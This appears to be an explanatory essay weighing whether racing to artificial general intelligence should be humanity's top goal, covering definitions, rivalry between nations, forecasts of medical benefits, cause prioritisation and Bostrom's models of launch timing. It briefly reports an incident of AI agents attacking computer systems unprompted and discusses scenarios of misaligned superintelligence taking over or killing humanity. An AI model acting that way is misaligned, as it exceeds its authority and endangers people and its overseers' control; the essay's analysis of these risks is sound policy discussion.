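# Should the race to artificial general intelligence be humanity's most important goal?

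## What does it mean to make the race to AGI humanity's most important goal?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds capable humans across most cognitive work, such as research, engineering, law and management. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, are trying to build it. Some of their leaders, along with some officials and philosophers, believe that building AGI soon, or before anyone else does, matters more than anything else people could do. Critics argue that a race would leave too little time for safety, that nobody would gain by winning it, or that AGI is the wrong goal.

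The idea combines four claims, and an argument for one of them often passes as an argument for all:

- The value claim: reaching AGI safely would do more good than any other achievement.
- The speed claim: reaching AGI sooner is better than reaching it later, even at some added risk.
- The priority claim: other goals should give way to AGI when governments and companies divide money and talent or write rules.
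- The rivalry claim: a particular country or company must get there before its rivals.

### How the four claims come apart

The value claim concerns what happens if AGI arrives and works as intended, so accepting it does not commit a person to a view on how likely that is, when it should happen or who should do it. For example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He describes the urgency as personal because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Yet he wrote the essay to ask developers for what he calls pacing, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development.

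The speed claim is about when AGI arrives, while the rivalry claim is about the order in which competitors reach it. A country can improve its place in that order by slowing its rivals, as the United States has tried to do by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. It is therefore consistent to want AGI to arrive late and to want a democracy to reach it first.

The priority claim tends to surface in disputes over particular rules. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that OpenAI has opposed some copyright regulation, arguing that it would hurt American prospects against China. One can accept the value claim without accepting the priority claim. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect advanced AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, with enormous possible benefits.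 They recommend preparing for this change by building institutions that prevent extreme concentrations of power, improving tools for collective decisions, and starting work early on the legal status of digital minds.

Someone who doubts the value claim may still have reason to fear a rival who believes it. A government that expects AGI to decide who dominates the world may spy, arm itself or attack because of that expectation, even if it is wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the dangers because the belief that AGI brings domination is enough to give states a motive to stop their adversaries from getting it.

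### Three definitions of AGI

Whether anyone has already reached AGI depends on how it is defined. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By that standard, evidence from paid work suggests that no one has. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI test AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, which took human professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% by July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), and stronger models have come out since.

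Models score higher on office work, but the conclusion is the same. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, do regularly, from graphic design to planning research projects. They graded the results as they would grade a colleague's, and the two best models scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two that topped Epoch's index of general capability, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

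OpenAI also uses a looser definition of AGI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", on its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI*. When the company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). At the same briefing, he left it to others to decide whether they agreed and called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". He added that the term no longer served as a contractual trigger, a reference to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI's two definitions therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether AGI has arrived.

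Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, sets a lower bar with "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. His "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, up to creating new scientific theories and symphonies, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. The claim that AGI is already here, or very nearly, is easiest to defend under the minimal definition, although Legg still treats minimal AGI as a forecast. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that "better than typical human performance" is a weaker test than the one he and Legg had discussed in public a year earlier.

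Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, said in an interview carried by CMSWire that AGI must exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all", including the ability to come up with a breakthrough conjecture as well as solve one. By this definition, AGI has not arrived. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) describes his proposed "Einstein Test", which would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and check whether it could arrive at general relativity.

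AI progress has not followed the order implied by Legg's scale, in which ordinary competence comes before exceptional achievement. In November 2026, AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, in the same month that the best models fell short of Epoch's standard for routine office tasks. A single date for "reaching AGI" may therefore hide what matters most to a given argument, whether that is automated research, automated labor or military power.

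Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain. Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend, even if their intentions are bad, so a well-aligned system could serve a tyrant. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Writers on AI often use "catastrophic" for something smaller. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for example, apply it to events that kill at least 100 million people or are comparably bad.

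### What makes a race, and what makes one dangerous

A race needs rivals, a finish line and a prize for being first. Countries compete over economic growth, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there is no "GDP race", because no level of output ends the contest. They put the finish line of an AGI race at a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. If no such lead is at stake, the country that comes second can catch up and has much less to fear.

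They also distinguish racing from merely working fast. An actor races, in their sense, when its decisions about AI come mainly from the wish to reach AGI before others do. The case for racing rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive advantage, that a nation's security depends on who that owner is, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. Refuting any one of them would badly weaken the case.

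Competition becomes dangerous when caution slows developers down, so that the careful ones fall behind, and when one competitor's accident can harm everyone, including people who aren't competing. The danger is greater if the winner takes the whole prize, because a competitor who is slightly behind then has the most to gain from cutting a test short. Rivalry by itself need not be dangerous, since marathon runners, for example, put only themselves at risk.

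### How AGI became a goal

The hope that one machine might solve humanity's other problems is older than the companies now pursuing it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Researchers now call the problem of meeting that condition alignment.

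According to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, Ben Goertzel introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" around 2007 to distinguish it from narrow AI, such as a program that can only play chess. Legg, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, DeepMind had a two-step plan from its first day: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. This plan sums up the claim that AGI is valuable, and it also gives AGI priority, since everything else comes second.

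OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its strategy director, Clark (2018), told a committee of the US House of Representatives that its goal was to ensure that powerful AI benefits all of humanity. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It also made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. *Our principles*, which Altman (2026) published as OpenAI's chief executive, keeps the mission but omits the charter's definition of AGI and its promise to stand aside. Altman does expect periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" on safety.

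After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the argument turned to competition between nations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect the main statements. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote in 2023 that the greatest single risk of AI was a Chinese victory. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the free world's survival would be at stake in the race to AGI, and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Altman and Amodei have also linked a more democratic world to democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states. These are rivalry claims, which, if true, apply even to someone who expects no cures or growth from AGI.

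By September 2026 the industry's leaders openly disagreed about the pace of development. Brockman closed the Astra briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Amodei published the call for pacing in the same month.

### AI capability and forecasts in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026, lead the public models, and Google is close behind. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) placed Google's Gemini 4 Argon level with Anthropic's previous Fable model, just below the top, in *The Epoch Brief*. None of the three companies has a long lead. In mathematics, the models now produce results that specialists had been seeking for generations, though people still choose the problems and supply the first strategies (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math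 and science research into days*, 2026).

AI also does a growing share of the work of building AI. Amodei reports this across the industry, including at Anthropic. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself* that OpenAI's coding agents log 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, and that the company says it has met its goal of an "automated research intern". AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help build their own successors, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei attributes a sharp acceleration since the summer to this loop and gives it as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other is an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to.

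Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. Legg has given minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, with full AGI following three to six years later. Hassabis, whose definition is far stricter, now expects AGI within two to three years, down from three to five at the start of 2026.

A panel of experts and experienced forecasters gave 2050 as its median date for AGI, using a demanding definition: AI that beats the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, whose author predicted AGI in 2027 without defining it, so the prediction cannot be scored.

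The recent record gives some support to the faster forecasts, including those of Legg and Hassabis. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. But 18 months of progress on measurable tasks is weak evidence of when AGI, as the panel defines it, will arrive, because that also depends on the office and freelance work where models still fall short.

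### Who holds which claim

The fullest defense of the speed claim comes from philosophers who count the people alive today who would die waiting for AGI. The people and groups already mentioned hold roughly the following positions.

| Who | Accepts | Rejects or qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Value; rivalry in part, from concern about authoritarian governments | Speed: wants slower gains in capability |
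| Altman and OpenAI | Value; rivalry between democracies and authoritarian states | Rivalry between companies, at least in the 2018 promise to help a safe project that came close first |
| Aschenbrenner; the US-China commission | Rivalry; for the commission, priority in public spending as well | |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Much of the value claim | Priority: would put effort into preparing for AGI |
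| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | High benefits from aligned AGI, for the sake of argument | Speed and rivalry: racing serves nobody's interest, the winner's included |
| Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* | | Priority: the term is too contested to guide research |

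## Why rank AGI above every other goal?

The main argument for ranking AGI first is that people use intelligence to pursue every other goal, from curing cancer to preventing war, and that AGI would make intelligence cheap and plentiful. Reaching AGI would therefore advance all the other goals at once, whereas a cure for cancer would achieve only one.

### Intelligence as an input to everything

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, defends the first step in a 2023 essay on the firm's website. He cites research that links intelligence to better outcomes in almost every part of life, including health, income and the ability to resolve conflicts. He also credits human intelligence with everything that separates modern life from subsistence farming, and concludes that developing AI is a "moral obligation". The research is weaker support than it looks, because it compares people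 with one another. A clever applicant may get a job only because the other applicants are less clever, and making them all cleverer would not create a second job. History is better evidence, since vaccines and fertilizers improved life for whole populations.

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman calls intelligence and energy the "fundamental limiters on human progress". He writes that with plenty of both, people could in theory have anything else. He adds "good governance" as a condition in parentheses, but an abundance of intelligence and energy doesn't guarantee it.

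Hassabis came to the same view through science. He told an audience at Stanford that he had seen too many big questions to tackle in one lifetime, so he decided to build a tool that would help with all of them (McDowell, 2026). He said he had thought from an early age that AGI was the most important thing a person could work on. He looks for "root node" problems, whose solutions open up whole new branches of research, and he thinks AGI would open up every branch.

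Good (1965) goes beyond the claim that AGI would be useful. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good therefore thought it important to build the machine soon. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations. No one did, and humanity has survived into the twenty-first century without one.

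Safe Superintelligence, a company that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, calls building safe superintelligence "the most important technical problem of our time". Its founding statement ranks this goal, which is limited to superintelligence that is safe, above other technical problems but doesn't compare it with political ones such as preventing war.

All these people except Good run or invest in AI companies, which is a good reason to check each step against independent evidence.

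### Cheap and plentiful intelligence

Falling prices support the second step. Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall to nearly the cost of electricity once machines can build data centers. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of one of its smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to it. But OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) warns against judging cost by the price of tokens, because a cheap model that needs several attempts and a person to check them may cost more per finished task than an expensive one.

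Computing power is harder to make plentiful. OpenAI has partnered with building trades unions to train more construction workers for its expansion, according to Fortune (2026). In a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Aims to Make AI the New Internet*, Altman suggested that 10 gigawatts of computing power, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, might let AI find a cure for cancer or provide a personal tutor for every student on earth. Without enough for both, he wrote, people would have to choose. If computing power is scarce, AGI would not advance every goal at once, and somebody would have to decide which came first.

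### Amodei's estimates for medicine and growth

*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay, gives the most detailed forecast. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can work alone for weeks, direct laboratory equipment, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system is much more capable than Legg's minimal AGI, so expecting minimal AGI by 2028 is not in itself a reason to expect Amodei's cures soon afterward.

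Amodei asks how much an extra unit of intelligence would help with a given task, which he calls the marginal return to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and a laboratory may likewise gain little from more thinking. He lists five things that can hold progress back however clever the researchers are:

- the speed of the physical world, since cells grow and patients respond at their own pace
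- missing data
- systems too chaotic for anyone to predict
- human constraints, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics.

He still expects high returns in biology. By his estimate, researchers make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and these discoveries account for more than half of all progress. The same few scientists often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

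Amodei therefore guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He doubts it could fit 100 years into one, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Within those five to ten years, he expects ways to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, a drop of at least 95% in cancer deaths, and cures for most mental illness. He also thinks the human lifespan could double to 150 years, since life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century. That comparison is weak, as he partly admits, because the earlier gain came mostly from saving children and another doubling would require slowing aging.

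He is less sure about growth, which depends more on institutions. His "dream scenario" is for developing economies to grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He calculates that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where output per person is about $2,000, to China's current level in five to ten years. It would take closer to ten, because at 20% a year, ignoring population growth, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten.

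Peace and democracy are the exception. Amodei sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to favor them, because it can help both sides of a conflict, and dictators can use better propaganda and surveillance. This is a problem for the last step of the argument, because giving more intelligence to two groups with opposing goals cannot move both closer to their goals.

### Results in mathematics and biology

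Mathematics provides the best evidence so far that cheap intelligence brings rapid progress, because mathematicians need little besides thought. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code humans have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

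On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September. Both problems are among the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

The Riemann proof still depended on a person. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). No one has yet explained the proof in a form that people can read. Alpöge's attempt exceeded 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026).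 Mathematicians value proofs partly for ideas that they can use elsewhere, and they can't yet get those ideas from this one.

In biology, the clearest success is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does. An average protein could take about 10<sup>300</sup> shapes, far too many to check one by one. AlphaFold learned from known structures which shapes were plausible, then predicted the structures of all 200 million known proteins within a year. Hassabis says three million researchers now use it.

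AlphaFold also needed experimental data, which intelligence could not supply. Biologists had spent decades determining about 150,000 protein structures with expensive equipment, and Hassabis says these were "just about enough data" to train the system (*AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a conversation between Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). He looks for problems with a vast number of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear measure of success. Mathematics and protein folding meet these conditions well, but reducing corruption or ending a war does not, so AI's success in mathematics and protein folding is a poor guide to what it will do about corruption or war.

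### Where progress waits for something else

Knowing a protein's shape is not enough to cure a disease. AlphaFold could predict protein structures with useful accuracy in 2020, but as of February 2026, the AI-assisted work on cancer drugs that Hassabis described to Fortune (2026) had still not reached clinical trials. He hoped it would by the end of the year.

Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, has gone further. In September 2026, Insilico began dosing patients in the drug's Phase 3 trial, the large study that normally precedes approval. Approval could take another three to four years if things go well, which would take up 30% to 80% of Amodei's window of five to ten years.

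Amodei's forecast for medicine depends at least as much on faster trials as on faster discovery. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with five years to find and refine it and seven to test it in people. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the total falls to 7.5 years, so the whole process is only 1.6 times as fast. Even instant discovery would leave the seven years of trials. If discovery is ten times faster and the trials shrink to one year, the total falls to 1.5 years, which is eight times as fast.

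Amodei responds that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to distinguish a small benefit from chance. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months because the vaccines worked very well. He expects AI to find more such treatments, which would each take about a year to test and approve, and many trials could run in parallel. His prediction is about drugs designed by far more capable AI, so rentosertib does not refute it. But the vaccines are an unusually favorable precedent, because researchers can learn within months during a pandemic whether a vaccine prevents infection, while lung scarring and Alzheimer's disease progress over years. Amodei accepts that aging is harder still, and that drugs against it will need some reliable early sign that they work.

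Institutions also cause delays. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that US regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice. They expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

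AGI could still do enormous good, because hundreds of drugs could go through trials at the same time. But faster regulators, more trial sites and better data would save lives no matter when AGI arrives, and AGI would do less good without them.

### The most important goal and the next dollar

Even if AGI is the most important goal, meaning the one that would do the most good if people achieved it, it may not be the best use of the next dollar or researcher. That depends on how much difference the extra dollar or researcher would make. Water is more important to a city than anything else it buys, but a city with full reservoirs gains little by buying more.

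Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, compare causes by three factors:

- Scale: how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
- Neglectedness: how few resources the problem already receives.
- Tractability: how much of the problem extra resources would solve.

A rough formula combines them by multiplying the scale by the share of the problem that doubling the budget would solve, then by the new money as a fraction of the current budget. The table applies it to an extra $100 million. All the figures in the table are invented round numbers, but the health figures imply a cost of $5,000 per life saved, which is close to what charity evaluators estimate for the best programs.

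| Use of the money | Scale | Current yearly budget | Effect of doubling the budget | Lives saved by an extra $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster AI capabilities | 20 million lives for each year that safe AGI comes sooner | $500 billion | AGI comes one year sooner | 4,000 |
| AI safety | 800 million lives: a 10% chance that AGI kills all 8 billion people | $500 million | Removes 1% of the risk | 1.6 million |
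| Global health | 4 million preventable deaths a year | $10 billion | Prevents half of the deaths | 20,000 |

In this example, safe AGI would save five times as many lives each year as ending all the preventable deaths in the last row. But an extra $100 million saves five times as many lives when spent on the health program as when spent on AGI capabilities. It adds 1% to the health budget and only 0.02% to capabilities spending. Others will fund AGI anyway, so the extra money can only make it arrive slightly sooner.

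Different assumptions would change the order. Capabilities spending would save as many lives as global health spending if doubling the budget brought AGI forward by five years instead of one. The result for AI safety is even more sensitive to the assumptions. If the chance of extinction is 1% and doubling the budget removes only a thousandth of it, the extra $100 million saves 16,000 lives, fewer than the health program. No one can measure either number well, so the huge figure for safety in the table is not evidence that safety work is the better buy. The figure for capabilities also assumes that going faster adds no danger. An increase of one in two million in the chance of extinction would cancel out the 4,000 lives it saves.

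The same reasoning applies to people. A researcher adds proportionally more to a small field than to a large one, although the researcher's particular skills may matter more than the field's size.

Amodei reasons similarly in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he explains that he usually talks about risks because market forces will deliver many of AI's benefits anyway, while people's choices can greatly change the risks. If he is right, the size of the benefits is a much stronger reason to protect them than to spend more public money on reaching them sooner.

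A supporter of the priority claim could fairly reply that private investors pay for most AI development and would not otherwise have spent the money on malaria nets. But this limits the claim to public money, scarce talent and the rules that governments write, where AGI does compete with other goals. A company such as Safe Superintelligence can have one goal and one product because other people look after everything else, so its example does not show that humanity should be equally single-minded.

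### Which problems can wait for superintelligence?

Another argument for the priority claim is that work on other problems will soon be redundant. If superintelligence turns out to be misaligned, it will take over, and the other problems will no longer matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve them. Either way, alignment is the only problem that needs work now. MacAskill and Moorhouse set out this argument to answer it.

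They accept part of this argument. If AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, searching by hand today helps only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that can reshape human preferences, since both will probably arrive late. But they argue that many other problems cannot wait.

Some dangers from AI will arrive before superintelligence can help. A group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company. Once it controlled the more powerful systems that came later, nobody else could use them to restore the balance of power. AI may also become good at spreading false beliefs before it becomes good at protecting people from them.

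Other problems may arise later but be solvable only now. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the last significant one on space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Political leaders serve for several years, so those in office when superintelligence arrives may have gained power well before then.

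Agreements to share power are the clearest case. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of being first to superintelligence and gaining control of everything. It would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources, which has the same average outcome but removes the 80% chance of ending up with nothing. Its rival, with an 80% chance of winning, can reason the same way. Both have a motive to sign an agreement while the result is uncertain, but the winner loses that motive once it has won. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise binding is very hard, though they think AI itself might help.

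Early work can also affect what help superintelligence gives and who gets it. Developers are now deciding whether AI advisers will flatter politicians or challenge them. Governments could change the procurement and security rules that keep many officials from using the best models, so that those officials have good advice when they most need it.

Someone who still thinks that most problems can wait could reasonably reply that these exceptions mostly concern power and institutions, and leave out most of science, medicine and engineering, where the bulk of research money goes. They could add that superintelligent advisers might speed up negotiations and find ways to verify treaties that countries cannot verify today. This reply is convincing for technical problems that do little harm in the meantime. It is much weaker for the distribution of power, because it depends on whoever controls superintelligence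 wanting to use it for everyone's benefit, which early agreements are meant to make more likely.

Even if the argument succeeds completely, it would not justify a race. It concludes that people should work on alignment now rather than on other goals, which supports spending more on safety. A case for building AGI faster would require a further premise about the harm of waiting, such as the lives lost to delay.

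The case for postponing other work also depends on when superintelligence will arrive. If it comes within a few years, a charity that stops looking for new malaria drugs today loses little. If AGI comes only in 2050, the median estimate of the expert panel described earlier, stopping now could leave a generation of patients without those drugs.

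## How much risk is worth taking to get AGI sooner?

About 62 million people die every year. If AGI could cure disease and slow aging, some of those deaths could be prevented each year it arrives sooner. But AGI might also kill everyone, and an extra year of safety research could make that less likely. The right balance depends on whose lives count. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, while an impersonal view also counts people who might never exist, such as the descendants humanity will have only if it survives.

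The philosopher Nick Bostrom has analyzed the problem from both sides, in papers 23 years apart, and they point in nearly opposite directions.

### Counting future generations

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began by estimating how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If advanced technology let 10 billion people live around each star, every second of delay in settling it would forgo more than 10 trillion lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second.

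Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these figures seem to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can hasten or delay technology by decades at most. If the supercluster's resources last a billion years, a ten-year delay wastes one hundred-millionth of them, whereas extinction wastes them all. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then justify a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million".

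Waiting can also add risk, because dangers such as asteroids and nuclear war build up year by year, while the danger from creating superintelligence comes all at once. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that superintelligence would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it arrived immediately, and that each extra year of alignment research would cut this by about one percentage point. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year. On these very uncertain estimates, delay would raise the total risk only if all other dangers combined, including engineered pandemics, added more than one point a year.

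The impersonal argument assumes that humanity will last a very long time if it survives AGI. In *Summary*, Harris describes a challenge from the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that reducing risk is less valuable when the risk is high. For example, if humanity faced a 20% chance of extinction every century, the survivors of this century could expect to get through only four more, on average. Safety would still matter, but it would no longer outweigh everything else by a factor of millions. Defenders of the impersonal argument can reply that aligned superintelligence would sharply reduce the risk from later dangers.

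Another assumption is that a future without humans would be worth less. The 2003 paper defines an existential risk as one that would destroy "Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically limit its potential. A large asteroid might do that, but AI systems that killed or displaced humanity could go on to build a thriving civilization of conscious minds, which would not be an existential catastrophe by this definition. Some utilitarians therefore argue that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species, which people who want as much well-being as possible have no reason to share. They agree that extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but point out that those people also stand to gain from the medical advances AGI could bring.

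This argument works only if the future of AI successors would be worth as much as humanity's, or very nearly. If it were worth half as much on average, a one-percentage-point cut in risk would still justify 5 million years of delay. No one knows whether advanced AI systems would be conscious. A system that had just killed eight billion people might also not care about anyone's well-being, which is a reason to expect less from it than from humanity.

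### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. His 2003 paper had already observed that someone who cares only about existing people should put more weight on speed, so the new paper is less of a reversal than it looks.

In his new paper, Bostrom responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI and titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive would then die of something else. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it a small daily risk of death keeps adding up. He prefers this to Russian roulette, a comparison critics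 of AI often make, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe.

His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. Suppose superintelligence brought medicine that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

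The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life:

highest acceptable risk = 1 − (q<sub>0</sub> · m<sub>1</sub>) / (q<sub>1</sub> · m<sub>0</sub>)

Here m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> are the quality of life before and after. If AGI raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the acceptable risk would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life also became twice as good, the acceptable risk would rise to 67%.

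In Bostrom's model, developing superintelligence at a 97% risk is about as good as never having it. That is a weak standard if people could instead wait a few years and face a much lower risk. Bostrom has since said that he did not mean the model to show that such a risk is acceptable.

### How long to wait

In a simplified model, the best launch date depends on the moral view chosen. Suppose the only aim is to maximize the chance of living to see safe AGI. Let P be the risk of catastrophe if AGI launches today, and k the proportion by which safety research reduces that risk each year. The hazard rate is the annual chance of dying from something else first.

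Waiting a year reduces the risk by k × P, but the person may die during that year and miss a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − P. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as k × P/(1 − P) is greater than the hazard rate.

If people have an average of 40 years left to live, their hazard rate is 2.5% a year. If k is 10%, the two sides are equal when P reaches 20%, since 0.10 × 0.20/0.80 is 0.025. A risk that starts at 50% takes about nine years to fall to 20%.

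On the impersonal view, individual deaths matter much less than whether humanity survives, so the relevant hazard is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AGI. If that chance is 0.1%, it is best to launch AGI when P has fallen to about 1%, which takes 39 years.

| Launch after | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today reaches safe AGI | Chance that humanity does |
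|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 years | 20% | 64% | 79% |
| 20 years | 7% | 57% | 91% |
| 39 years | 1% | 37% | 95% |

The 39-year wait is best for humanity, but it gives a person alive today worse odds than launching at once.

The hazard rate of 2.5%, which Bostrom also uses, probably makes waiting look worse than it is. If 62 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, the actual death rate is about 0.8%, because so many people are young. At that rate, the same rule gives a wait of about 19 years. The best wait for people alive today is between 9 and 19 years, since their death rate will rise as they age.

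Bostrom's own timing model adds up years of life instead of chances of survival, but its results are similar. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, his formula gives a wait of 9.4 years. If the starting risk is below about 19%, launching immediately is best under the formula.

In the model, the best wait is longest when safety research makes slow progress, but enough to justify a delay. If the 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting achieves so little. If it falls by 90% a year, the best wait is under two years, because the work is soon done.

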